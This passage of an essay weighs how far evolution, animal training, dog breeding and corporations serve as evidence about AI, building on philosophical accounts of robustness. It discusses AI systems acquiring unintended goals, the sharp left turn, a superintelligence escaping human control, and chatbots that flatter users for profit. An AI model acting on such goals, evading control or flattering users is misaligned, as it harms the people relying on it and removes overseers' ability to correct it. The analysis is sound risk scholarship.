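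This extra premise causes problems when models contradict each other. Clouds are too small for climate models to simulate directly, so different models represent them with different equations. Suppose two models both predict that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 2°C. If the choice of cloud equations matters, at most one of the models can be adequate except by luck, so the hypothesis that both are adequate is false. If the choice doesn't matter, the second model was bound to repeat the first one's result, so its result could not have ruled anything out.

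### Witnesses in two rooms

Harris illustrates this dilemma with a murder investigation. In Room A, at most one person saw the crime, and anyone else can only guess or lie. In Room B, either everyone saw it or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer, so a second answer adds no evidence. In Room A, the detective cannot explain agreement by supposing that everyone is a witness, but agreement is still evidence, because the more people name the same suspect, the more likely it is that one of them is the witness.

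Suppose Room A holds ten people, exactly one of whom saw the murder and will tell the truth, while the rest guess at random among five suspects. The detective starts by giving each suspect a probability of 20%. If the first person names the gardener, his probability rises to 28%. It reaches 44% if the first three people all name him, 68% if the first six do, and 100% if all ten do.

Harris suggests that agreement among models may sometimes count as evidence even without an explanation of why they agree, because each additional model makes it more likely that at least one of them is adequate. This fits how many people use AI analogies. They doubt each comparison but suspect that one of them must be roughly right. But the detective knew that there was a witness and how many people were in the room, whereas nobody knows how many comparisons with AI are possible or whether any of them is a good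 guide.

The dilemma may be less general than Harris believes. She argues that a detective who doesn't know which room she is in still cannot use Schupbach's account, because in each room either the hypothesis or its rival is missing. That doesn't seem to follow, because an uncertain detective can take seriously both a hypothesis that fits only Room B and a rival that fits only Room A, and a second answer may help her choose between them.

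### Agreement on something false

Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, goes further and rejects both the argument from conditional independence and the argument from independent lies. He objects that conditional independence is too easy to satisfy. If a claim is true, a slightly altered repeat of an experiment should succeed just as often whether or not the original did. The repeat then counts as independent, so scientists could raise the claim's probability to its upper limit by running nearly the same experiment over and over. Nobody thinks strong support is that easy to get, and if it were, there would be no special reason to use diverse methods.

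This objection overlooks that the condition must also hold if the claim is false. If a woman weighs 200 pounds and her scale reads 300, it will very probably read 300 when she weighs herself again, so the repeat fails the test, as it should. Hudson comes close to this answer when he traces the problem to causes that the two procedures share and that are unrelated to the truth.

His examples of false agreement are harder to dismiss. In one, three people in the sixteenth century explain why they think the sun goes around the Earth. One trusts the Church, another finds Copernicus's arguments unconvincing, and the third has read the ancient astronomer Ptolemy. They reach the same false belief by different routes.

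Hudson also discusses a case from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which several witnesses report the same license plate. A plate with six letters or digits has more than two billion possible values, so ten people would almost never all guess the same one. Salmon thought the witnesses' agreement would be strong evidence even if none of them was especially reliable. But the driver may have a trick plate that displays a false number. The witnesses' normal eyesight would then lead them all to report the same false number.

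But trick plates are rare, so ten matching reports still make the number very probable. The license plate example also shows why agreement among AI analogies is weaker evidence than it may seem. With two billion possible numbers, reports would almost never match by accident. The claim that a powerful system can come to serve aims other than its makers' is far less specific, and a great many episodes in history would fit it.

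Hudson recommends using different methods to discover different things instead of relying on convergence. If an object tastes sweet, is whitish inside and crunches, it is probably an apple, and each observation adds a new property instead of confirming an old one. The belief that everything circles the Earth would have done badly on such a test, because Galileo's telescope showed moons circling Jupiter and phases of Venus that were hard to reconcile with the old astronomy. For AI, this advice means asking what else we should expect to see if the shared conclusion is true, which may be more useful than finding a fifth analogy that supports the same conclusion.

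### How much independence is enough

Dethier (2022), in *The Unity of Robustness*, defends agreement among models without requiring strict independence. To find out how fast a dropped object is moving after one second, a person can use a radar gun or a model of gravity. Either can justify more confidence that the speed is about 10 meters per second, and either can mislead if it is faulty. Dethier concludes that the same formula applies to both. For a claim H and two results A and B, it is

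P(A and B | H) / P(A and B | not H) = (S₁/S₂) × (likelihood ratio of A) × (likelihood ratio of B).

S₁ measures how strongly the two results are associated if H is true. It is P(A and B | H) divided by P(A | H) × P(B | H), so it equals 1 when the results are independent. S₂ is the corresponding ratio if H is false.

Suppose each result has a probability of 80% if the claim is true and 40% if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose also that the results are independent if the claim is true. The strength of their combined evidence then depends on how often they would occur together if the claim were false.

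| Probability of both results if the claim is false | S₁/S₂ | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 16% (independent) | 1 | 4 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 40% (always together) | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The third row shows that two results can depend on each other somewhat and still provide more support together than either does alone. In the bottom row, a shared error produces both results or neither whenever the claim is false. The combined ratio is then lower than the 2 that a single result gives, so learning the second result should make us slightly less confident, because the two results always match if the claim is false but not if it is true. The top row illustrates Schupbach's insight. If the claim is false, the most likely explanation of the first result may be one that predicts the second will not appear. In that case, the two results will seldom occur together unless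 the claim is true.

Dethier also responds to the worry about contradictory models. A Newtonian model of the solar system rests on a strictly false theory, but it predicts the positions of planets very well. Two models with incompatible assumptions can therefore both be reliable about what people want to learn from them.

He concedes that agreement among models will often provide weaker support than agreement among experiments. Scientists tend to build many different models of things they understand poorly, since detailed knowledge would eliminate most of them. Greater knowledge increases the variety of experiments, because it reveals new ways to measure the same thing. It can also be nearly impossible to judge how much support agreement provides when the models are complicated and share flaws. Both cautions apply to analogies with AI.

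### Why analogies need a bridging principle

Evolution and conquest really happened, unlike the events in a model, but nothing about future AI caused them. So even if a claim about AI is true, its truth doesn't explain why the historical cases agree, just as an intervention's effectiveness doesn't explain the output of two epidemic models.

Doboszewski and Elder (2024), in *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope*, argue that robustness matters most at the frontiers of science, where there are no earlier results to check a method against. The team behind the first image of a black hole had a single array of radio telescopes and no comparable instrument to check it against. They processed the same data in several ways and got much the same image each time. Advanced AI is also a frontier, but the astronomers had data from the black hole itself, while an argument from history has no data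 from the AI systems it is about.

An argument from historical cases to AI needs a bridging principle, a general claim that covers both. One candidate is that when someone selects a thing for how it performs, it tends to acquire aims that differ from what they wanted. If this is true, it helps explain what happened in evolution and in dog training, and it predicts something similar for AI. The historical cases are evidence for the principle, and they can support the claim about AI only as far as the principle does.

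Lehtinen, in *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* (2018), gives an example of evidence supporting a claim indirectly, through a theory. Lava on the ocean floor preserves the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at the time it cooled. In the 1950s scientists found that this direction varied with the age of the lava, which supported the theory of continental drift. The theory also implies that the climate of a place changed as the continents moved. The lava therefore supports a claim about past climates, although it would have no bearing on them without the theory.

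Not every general statement lets evidence for one claim support another. Otherwise, someone could join continental drift to the claim that the moon is green cheese and say that the lava supports both. Lehtinen prevents this by giving credit only to the parts of a theory needed to derive the evidence. The same restriction rules out a bridging principle that merely lists cases. "Dogs, companies and AI systems all come to serve unintended aims" mentions AI, but the history of dogs supports only the part about dogs. A better principle has to identify a mechanism, and there must be some reason to think that the mechanism operates in AI.

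Once someone has stated the principle, Schupbach's conditions can help test it against its rivals. These are local explanations, such as the appetites that dogs and people inherit, or the greed of a company's owners. Studying another animal with inherited appetites would not rule out the appetite explanation, just as testing another pollen would not have shown Brown whether the motion was peculiar to pollen. A case in which selection had the same effect on something with no appetites would help rule it out, as Brown's powdered minerals did for explanations specific to pollen.

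### Norton's facts of analogy

This connection is central to the philosopher of science John Norton's theory of analogy. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), he argues that no general rule about similarities and differences can separate good analogies from bad ones. He holds that an analogy is justified by a particular fact about the two things compared, which he calls the fact of the analogy. In 1610 Galileo reported bright points in the dark part of the Moon, close to the edge of the sunlit part. The points grew until they merged with the sunlit part, and he inferred that they were mountaintops catching the sunrise, as mountaintops do on Earth. The inference was sound because on both bodies light travels in straight lines and high ground blocks it, regardless of how much the Moon resembled the Earth in other ways.

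A bridging principle serves the same purpose, but it usually has less support. Galileo could take the behavior of light for granted, while people who argue from dogs and companies are trying to establish their principle and apply it to AI at the same time. Norton also holds that the facts that justify such inferences are local, each covering a limited range of things, which is a reason to distrust any principle broad enough to cover dogs, empires and software. A narrower principle about systems trained by reward would be easier to test and more likely to hold for AI, but the fall of the Aztec Empire would no longer be evidence for it.

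## What evolution and animal training suggest about trained AI

Evolution and animal training both concern how selection or reward shapes what a creature does and wants, so they are the analogies most likely to support a narrow principle about systems trained by reward. The best evidence from each supports a different claim, though people often treat them as the same story. Human evolution suggests that selecting for a result can produce a creature that wants something else. The best-documented failures of animal training suggest that an animal's existing tendencies can override a behavior that its trainer is still rewarding.

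### Fitness and contraception

Natural selection makes genes more common when the bodies that carry them pass on more copies. An organism's success at this is called its inclusive genetic fitness, which counts both its own offspring and the help it gives to relatives who share its genes. This process built the human brain, yet few people care about fitness for its own sake, and contraception is very common. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* describes an imaginary offer to kill you now and turn your atoms into a being that does nothing but spread your genes. A person who wanted genetic fitness above all would accept at once, but most people would be horrified.

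*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* describes the usual argument that if evolution optimized people for genetic fitness and they still use contraception, then developers who optimize an AI system for some goal should not expect the system to pursue it.

The best-known technical version is in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The paper uses "base optimizer" for a training process and "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Its example is natural selection and the human brain, and its main concern is that the two optimizers might have different goals. Soares later added a claim about timing, known as the sharp left turn. He expected an AI system's abilities to increase suddenly at some point and its good behavior to fail to keep up, much as human abilities grew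 beyond anything that selection had prepared people for.

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of sweetness. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweet foods because those foods were rich in energy, and people then invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that what an AI system ends up wanting will be related to its training in a complicated way that engineers may be unable to predict.

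*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that sucralose is a poor example of people departing from what selection favored. Selection favored reproduction, and eating energy-rich food was only a means to it. Where food is plentiful, a sweet tooth leads to obesity, which harms health and fertility, so a calorie-free sweetener may aid reproduction. Contraception is a better example because it prevents reproduction directly.

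Evolution has no goals, but the argument from evolution does not need it to have any. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* describes a version that compares evolution to a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. A more serious objection is that fitness only measures how strongly selection acts, while selection favored particular traits, such as attachment to one's children, that people still have. An observer 100,000 years ago who expected humans to keep loving their children, sympathizing with each other and taking revenge would have been right. On this reading, evolution suggests that trained tendencies last, and that developers' difficulty is knowing which tendencies their training favors.

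*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* goes further and counts humans as an evolutionary success, since intelligence made the species far more numerous. It argues that if intelligent species regularly lost interest in reproducing, we should find the ruins of earlier civilizations whose builders died out. But we know of only one species that has built a civilization, which isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, and in many countries people now have too few children to replace themselves. Population size is also weak evidence of what people want.

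### One training run or two

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the contraception argument compares humans from two different training runs, ancestral and modern, although it seems to describe one system that behaved differently after training. Nobody alive today grew up in the ancestral environment. Each person's brain starts learning afresh in the modern world, from pleasure and pain and from its own mistaken predictions. The comparison is like training one copy of a program on chess and a fresh copy on poker, then finding that they play differently.

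In an exchange over a critical essay, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope put the objection in a form that fits the likelihood ratio. If systems trained by reward simply do what their training teaches them, people who grow up in very different surroundings should still behave differently, because their rewards differed. If such systems often develop strange goals, people should differ too. Both hypotheses predict the difference, so observing it does little to favor either. Pope doesn't believe the first hypothesis, but considers it closer to the truth than most people on LessWrong do.

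This objection removes most of the support that the change in behavior seemed to provide, but it does not explain why people want things other than fitness. Our ancestors presumably wanted food, sex and status long before condoms existed, so what people wanted already differed from what selection favored before the modern world.

Pope gives a separate explanation for that gap in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection had no way to make them value it directly, whereas AI systems encounter human values throughout their training. The difference is real, but it may matter less than Pope suggests. Our ancestors understood having grandchildren, which is close to fitness, and selection still left most people with many desires that compete with wanting grandchildren. An AI system could likewise understand a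 goal and still care more about other things.

Pope also argues that the sharp left turn happened because human culture began to preserve some of what individuals learned. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it does so about 1.2 billion times in twenty years, while selection makes one small adjustment to the species' genes per generation. In most animals, everything an individual has learned disappears when it dies. Pope estimates that if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of that learning, it would still advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers can't get a comparable speedup by preserving learning that was previously lost, because they already use most of their computing power to train one large system instead of searching through millions of small ones.

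Pope says that to repeat what evolution did, a developer would have to build a learner whose objective left out human values, give it about a billion times more optimization power than the process that built it, and then leave it unsupervised. Pope compares drawing lessons from this to studying a carmaker whose cars blew up because it used land mines as hubcaps, which would teach other carmakers nothing.

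This comparison works well against the sharp left turn, because Pope has identified a specific cause that AI development lacks, but it works less well against the claim about goals. Selection acts on results, so it equally favors a creature that wants the result and one that wants the things that usually lead to it, as long as both do equally well. The same could be true of a training process that scores only behavior, whether or not it contains a second learner.

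### What evolution corresponds to

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) argues that people have matched evolution with the wrong part of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as broadly capable as a person. In the usual analogy, evolution corresponds to an automated search that does most of the design work and produces an intelligent system its programmers do not understand. Byrnes expects engineers to design the learning method themselves, so they would take evolution's place in the analogy.

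| In humans | Usual evolution analogy | Byrnes's analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training process | The engineers who write the code |
| The genome | The system's internal settings | The code for training and running the system |
| Learning within one lifetime | Whatever the finished system works out in use | The training process |
| How an adult thinks and acts | How the finished system behaves | How the finished system behaves |

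Byrnes argues mainly from history. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds without running an automated search through generations of wings. People likewise invented the well-known learning algorithms themselves. Automated search is good at producing complicated things that take little computing to run, such as a program that recognizes trucks in pictures, but learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles and take enormous amounts of computing.

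Byrnes's table is more convincing than his forecast. He doubted that a system like the language model GPT-3, whose internal workings came from automated training, could become an AGI by itself. Language models have since become much more capable through such training, and their developers still understand little about how they work internally, so one part of the usual analogy fits better than it did in 2021. Byrnes also expected that controlling a system's goals would be very hard in either case, and never offered his argument as reassurance.

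Byrnes has since used a thought experiment to show how the same worry can arise from a different analogy. A designer called Ev, working on the savannah 100,000 years ago, wants people to leave many descendants. She gives them a learning brain and sensible rewards, such as pain when they are injured and pleasure when they eat something sweet. After testing her design there, she leaves people alone. They later invent video games and take up astrology, and some take drugs to change the appetites she gave them.

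Ev is imaginary, although the modern behavior is real. The story depends on people continuing to learn after Ev has left, so it fits an AI system that keeps learning on its own in new surroundings better than one whose parameters stay fixed after training. Pope's point about separate training runs is weaker against a system that keeps learning, because its later learning is itself training that the developers did not design.

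### What developers can do that natural selection could not

The philosopher William MacAskill criticized the evolution analogy in his review of the 2025 book. He accepts that it gives a layperson the gist of AI training and shows that a system in new conditions won't automatically do what its training rewarded. But he denies that it shows how hard alignment is, meaning getting an AI system to have the aims its developers intend. Natural selection had no foresight, whereas developers want their systems to behave well in new conditions and can prepare for that. They can test a system in many settings, including ones chosen to provoke bad behavior. They can also correct it in much finer detail than selection could, look inside it to some extent, and avoid rewarding a desire for power.

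In *More Was Possible*, Collier (2025) adds that today's most capable systems learn from text that people wrote, which carries human values and ways of thinking. When these systems have acted against people's interests, their apparent motives have been easy to understand. For instance, a chatbot that flatters its users keeps them coming back, which makes it more profitable. This is a reason to doubt that training will produce goals as different from ours as ours are from spreading our genes.

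Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill had misread the role of evolution in the book. On Gillen's reading, evolution and several examples from AI support only the first step, that training shapes a system's preferences in complicated ways that people do not understand well. This step implies only that alignment is not trivial. The book's much stronger conclusion also requires that some of these complications be hard to notice and hard to fix, and that others appear only after a system has thought for a long time, changed itself or built other systems. MacAskill's list of tools is relevant to those further premises but does not challenge the first step.

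Gillen's version is a better argument than the one MacAskill attacked, though probably few readers would find it in a popular book that rarely separates a single training run from the whole process of development. Gillen's version also makes evolution less important, because most of the disagreement is now about how well developers can find and fix problems. MacAskill's point about testing is limited here, because developers can't safely test how a system would behave if it could overpower them. They would have to give it that ability or convince it that it had it.

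Bensinger (2025), in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise denies that the book's main case rests on evolution, and restates the argument without it in three steps. First, training for success tends to produce minds with many internal drives that happen to balance out in training. Second, today's AI systems show signs of such drives. Third, developers' fixes seem to cover up the problems without removing their causes, so safeguards that work in English may fail when a user switches to Portuguese. The second and third steps are about AI systems themselves, so evidence from those systems can settle them. The first is the general principle that evolution was meant to illustrate, so without the analogy it needs other support, and Bensinger thinks theory provides some.

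Evolution is still one well-documented case in which selecting for results produced minds that want some of the usual causes of those results instead of the results themselves. A single case is not enough to estimate how often this happens, and it does not show that such a mind would be dangerous.

### The pigs that stopped saving

Animal training largely avoids Pope's objection, because a trainer can follow the same animal from its first reward onward. The most useful failures come from Keller and Marian Breland, former students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained animals for zoos, shops and television commercials. They trained by reward, a method psychologists call operant conditioning. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) reviews fourteen years of this work.

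The Brelands wanted a raccoon to put coins in a piggy bank, and they expected no trouble. The raccoon soon learned to pick up a coin. But once it had to drop the coin into a metal box, it rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out and held on to it for several seconds. When the raccoon had to deposit two coins for each reward, it spent up to several minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse even though it earned the raccoon no food, and the Brelands had to abandon the display.

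Pigs learned a similar task quickly and did it well at first, carrying four or five large wooden coins to a bank for each reward. Over the following weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with its snout and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer got enough to eat. The Brelands suspected the pigs weren't hungry enough, but making them hungrier only strengthened the habit.

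Pigs root in the ground for food, and a raccoon may rub a crayfish to remove its shell. The Brelands concluded that trained behavior tends to drift toward an animal's natural ways of getting food, even when this means the animal gets food later or not at all. They called this instinctive drift.

The usual worry about reward is that a learner will find an easier way to earn it, as a dog does when it behaves well only while its owner is watching. The pigs did almost the reverse, giving up food to do something nobody had rewarded. Their behavior is therefore poor evidence that AI systems will chase high scores by unintended means, but better evidence that a learner's earlier tendencies can return after training seems to have succeeded.

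Another of the Brelands' cases shows how behavior can change with the setting. A chicken in a long cage learned to pull a loop that swung a small bat at a ball. If the ball reached the back fence, the chicken got food at the far end of the cage. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, well-trained chickens jumped onto the field and chased the ball, pecking at it, although this earned them nothing. These were the same individuals before and after the change, unlike ancestral and modern humans. Their training had worked partly because the cage had always kept them away from the ball.

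AI systems have no instinct to root or peck. But a language model picks up many habits from human writing before its developers start rewarding particular behavior, and those habits might return as the animals' instincts did. A more important difference is that a trainer can't redesign a pig's brain, and rewarding the pig with food leaves its urge to root intact. Training an AI system changes the internal settings that produce its behavior, so it might remove an unwanted tendency altogether. That depends on whether the tendency affects the system's score. If the tendency never appears during training, there is little pressure to remove it, just as nothing in the caged chickens' training discouraged them from chasing the ball.

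The failures are well documented, but we can't tell from them how often training fails. The Brelands chose their examples more or less at random from a large number of failures, without saying how many attempts had succeeded. They had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, with enough success to run a business. In one task, a chicken had to peck a plastic capsule off a slide. At least 20% of the birds failed because they dragged the capsules into the cage and pounded them on the floor, but most of the others learned the task easily.

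Some psychologists took the paper as a rejection of the science of conditioning. In Cattle Dog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, Marian Breland Bailey recalls that Skinner did too at first, though they later made up. The paper defends conditioning as a technique but objects to the assumption that animals start as blank slates that any reward can shape equally well. It supports the narrow claim that a trainer cannot predict a learner's behavior from the rewards alone. The learner's earlier tendencies also matter, and they may not show until weeks later or until the setting changes.

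### Lion cubs and chimpanzees

In an interview, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies risks from AI, repeated a more frightening comparison from an art podcast, which likened developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when young, and the people raising it may treat it with great kindness, but it is fundamentally alien to them and could tear their faces off as an adult.

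The Brelands reported particular cases, but this comparison is an illustration. Adult lions and chimpanzees are strong enough to maim people, and some have done so, but the comparison includes no data on how many hand-raised chimpanzees attack their keepers or what provokes them. The claim that AI is alien in the same way is supplied by the person making the comparison. Matthew Barnett, who complains that people choose such analogies selectively, asks why Cotra picked a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever.

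The comparison with chimpanzees is still a fair reason to doubt that an AI system will turn out well because its developers treat it like a beloved child. An upbringing that suits a human child may affect another kind of mind differently. The comparison also shows that gentle behavior from a weak animal is poor evidence of how it will behave when it is strong. Neither point makes it likely that an AI system will turn against its developers. A chimpanzee inherits its adult temperament largely from ancestors that nobody bred to live with people, whereas developers repeatedly modify AI systems and discard the ones that behave badly.

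### What dogs show

If a family raised a puppy and a baby chimpanzee in the same house with equal care, most people would feel much safer with the dog once both had grown up. Much of the difference comes from breeding, since people have spent thousands of years favoring dogs that live and work well with them. AI training resembles both breeding and upbringing. Developers shape the system itself, as breeders shape a breed, and they teach it by rewarding what it does, as an owner trains a puppy.

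Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, considers breeding a better analogy than natural selection because developers shape AI systems deliberately. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) would quite likely show both traits across the whole range of present human behavior. He adds that if the friendliest and smartest of them carefully kept the breeding program going, it might not break down until their abilities were far beyond ours. This is a conjecture, since nobody has tried it, and the documented success with dogs is more modest.

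Breeding also has unwanted side effects. People bred bulldogs and pugs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. Natural selection can also leave apparent flaws uncorrected. A tiger is bright orange, which does it little harm because the deer it hunts can't easily tell orange from green. Skeptics of the breeding analogy argue that AI developers will miss far more unwanted traits than dog breeders do, because a breeder starts with a familiar animal that can vary only so much. On the other hand, developers have much finer control. They can train a system on billions of examples of what they want, and this has produced systems that write fluent English, which no breeder could achieve with a dog.

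Dog breeding shows that people can produce good behavior by selecting for it, and that the behavior can last for generations while people live with the animals and watch them. We cannot infer from this how dogs would behave if they became more capable than their owners. Dogs depend on people for food and shelter, and no breeder has had to find out how a friendly breed would behave if it no longer needed people and they could not control it.

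## What corporations and colonization suggest about control of AI

Corporations and colonial armies are better analogies for thinking about power than dogs, which have never been able to overrule their owners. A large company can do things that no individual could, and in the early sixteenth century a few hundred Spaniards helped bring down empires of millions. Neither analogy has much to do with training by reward, so they aren't good evidence about what aims an AI system will have. They are more useful for judging whether people can stay in control of a capable agent whose aims differ from their own.

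### How a company can do what nobody in it wants

Ajeya Cotra has also compared AI to corporations, which consist of people but often pursue something other than a simple average of what those people want. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, makes this idea more exact by defining an agent as something that has something like beliefs about how things are, something like desires about how they should be, and the ability to act on both. Economists and political scientists explain firms and states by treating them as agents in this sense. List argues that if they can't do without such explanations, we have a provisional reason to accept that these organizations really are agents. Pedestrians on a street don't form a group agent, and neither do villagers who merely cooperate on a project. List describes group agents as AI systems whose "hardware" is social instead of electronic.

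Drawing on earlier work on group decisions, List notes that a group can even adopt a view that all its members reject. Suppose three directors agree that their company should open a mine only if it would be safe, legal and profitable, and they vote on each condition separately.

| | Safe? | Legal? | Profitable? | Open the mine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
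| Carla | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The company | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes |

The company opens the mine even though all three directors oppose it, each for a different reason. Three people in one room would probably notice this and vote again, but a firm might not if its engineers, lawyers and accountants each settle one question and never meet.

The mine's problem comes from a rule for combining people's judgments, and developers don't make AI systems by adding up votes. If AI systems turn out to have unintended goals, the cause will probably be different. The mine therefore adds little to what evolution suggests about how such goals arise, but it does show that people can set up an agent, staff it entirely themselves and still get a result that none of them wanted.

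### Old, slow AIs

The science fiction writer Charles Stross, in *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". Companies may make cars, brew beer or sell insurance, but they all pursue revenue because they would go under without it. Stross compares revenue to breathing. People who worry about AI similarly argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so systems with very different goals might all try to get them. Their usual example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips.

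Stross thinks regulation can restrain companies, though not reliably. Laws have made cars much safer since the 1950s, when seat belts weren't standard, and the 1970s, when cars had no crumple zones. But regulators often come from the industry they regulate, because few other people understand it, and they may favor their former colleagues. Rules can also come too late. In 2011 the European Union began requiring websites to warn visitors about cookies, small files that can track them. Stross says this would have been a good idea in the mid-1990s, but by 2011 websites had other ways to track people.

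Such failures usually leave the public unprotected, and the company's owners may be happy with them. A car company that resists seat belts to save money is doing roughly what its shareholders want. The closest parallel is an AI system that serves its owner well at everyone else's expense, which is a serious problem but a different one from an AI system that nobody can control. Corporate history is much more useful for understanding the first problem than the second.

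In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, draws a different conclusion from the same comparison. He starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. To Chiang, this sounds like a technology startup, which grows as fast as it can and destroys its competitors. He says both lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. He grants that people run corporations and presumably have insight, but says that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He suspects that technologists fear a ruthless AI because they are used to ruthlessness in business.

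That may explain why the fear comes easily to them, but it doesn't affect whether the fear is justified. Someone who worries about floods only because a pipe once burst at home may still live on a flood plain. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to Chiang, accepts the comparison and extends it to evolution, which optimizes relentlessly for reproduction, and to politics, which does the same for getting elected. If several unrelated processes each pursue one thing at the expense of everything else, that is a reason to check whether AI might do so too.

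### Why a corporation is a poor model of a superintelligence

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* presents Yudkowsky's objections to the analogy. A company far outperforms an individual only when many people can work on parts of a task at once. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had taken up the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than let its strongest player choose the moves. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against a team made up of the rest of the world.

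Adding people doesn't make a company think faster. *Are corporations superintelligent* argues that no number of people will ever program an operating system in one minute. Companies also often follow plans that outsiders can see are bad, and they put little effort into improving how they reason. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to differ on all these points. It could think much faster than people, work on a hard problem as one large mind, improve its own methods and run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly.

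Most of these differences would make an AI system harder to control than a company. They are therefore a poor objection to the claim that AI will be at least as hard to control as corporations have been, but a much better one to the claim that people have coped with corporations and will cope with AI in the same way.

One advantage companies have over AI systems is their legal rights. Stross quotes a treatise from the 1790s that lists owning property, making contracts and going to court among the powers of a corporation. Companies also pay lobbyists to change the rules that restrain them. An AI system without legal rights would have to do such things through people or by deceiving them. This makes AI easier to restrain as long as people withhold those rights and can tell who is really behind a purchase or a contract.

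### Grace's test

If corporations are powerful agents with goals of their own, it seems odd that they haven't destroyed us. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, turns this into an objection to the usual argument that AI will cause a catastrophe. She restates the argument with corporations in place of AI systems, roughly as follows:

1. Corporations pursue goals, because doing so is economically useful.
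2. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals that humanity would want, and most other goals conflict badly with human interests because they are easier to reach with more power.
3. Corporations can do far more than individuals, so they will come to control the future, with terrible results.

Grace agrees that the restated argument points to real problems with corporations, but people don't generally think those problems will end humanity. If the argument fails for corporations, it leaves something out, and anyone who applies it to AI needs to explain what is missing.

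Grace anticipates the reply that corporations are less dangerous because they are made of people, aren't smart enough, or don't pursue their goals consistently enough. She says any of these may be right, but then the argument about AI has to mention it and show that AI is different. Yudkowsky tries to do this with his list of differences. He and Grace disagree less than they seem to, since both think the danger depends on features that corporations lack. They disagree about whether AI systems will have those features, and to what degree, and the history of corporations can't settle that.

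Corporations are a better guide to AI if no single AI system gets far ahead of the rest. A company has to deal with rivals its own size, governments and trading partners, all run by people who think about as fast as its own managers. AI systems would also face equals if many of them stayed at about the same level. But Yudkowsky describes how one AI project's two-month lead could grow into an enormous one if its system began improving itself. Even if AI systems kept each other in check, people would not necessarily be in charge.

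*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects that Grace picked the wrong organizations, because we should expect the greatest risks to come from the most powerful ones, and the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company. States also belong in the analogy. In *The Handover* (2023), the political scientist David Runciman groups them with corporations as artificial agents that people built long before computers. The New Statesman (2023) quotes his description of them as "artificial versions of ourselves". A summary of the book for the Hay Festival says that states and corporations have made people richer, safer and healthier, but may yet destroy us.

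The good record of states is less reassuring. They have had nuclear weapons for about eighty years without destroying civilization. But if the chance of such a disaster were 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of getting through eighty years would be 0.999⁸⁰, or about 92%, so the safe record would be nearly as likely as if there were no risk. Even at 1 in 100 a year, the chance would be about 45%. Eighty years without a catastrophe is therefore good evidence against a large yearly risk but very weak evidence against a small one. The record is also harder to interpret because a catastrophe might have left nobody to write about it.

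Grace's objection is still strong against the claim that a powerful agent with imperfect goals must lead to disaster, but it is much weaker against the claim that such an agent might. Grace similarly concludes that catastrophe from AI is a reasonable concern, but she can't see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Control through the people inside

People control corporations partly by controlling the individuals within them. An executive told to break the law may refuse for fear of prison, however much money the company would make. Yudkowsky points out that even if a company assassinated a rival's chief executive, the people who took the legal risk would not get all the benefits. Tobacco companies have behaved terribly, but their staff would still balk at a plan that would kill everyone, including them.

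This kind of control has gaps even now. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. List recounts that an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts held nobody as responsible as the harm seemed to warrant. List calls this a responsibility gap and thinks we can close it by holding the company itself responsible, for example by taking away its assets or its permission to operate.

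AI systems could leave wider gaps in responsibility than companies do. A company is made up of people and can't act unless some of them do, whereas people only create an AI system, which may need little or nothing from them once it is running. List compares its designers to the parents of an adult. He would allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if engineers had made them capable of moral reasoning, or if some person or organization had agreed in advance to accept liability. The second condition is easier to check and would ensure that somebody pays for the damage, but it wouldn't stop a system from causing damage if the system had no reason to care who paid.

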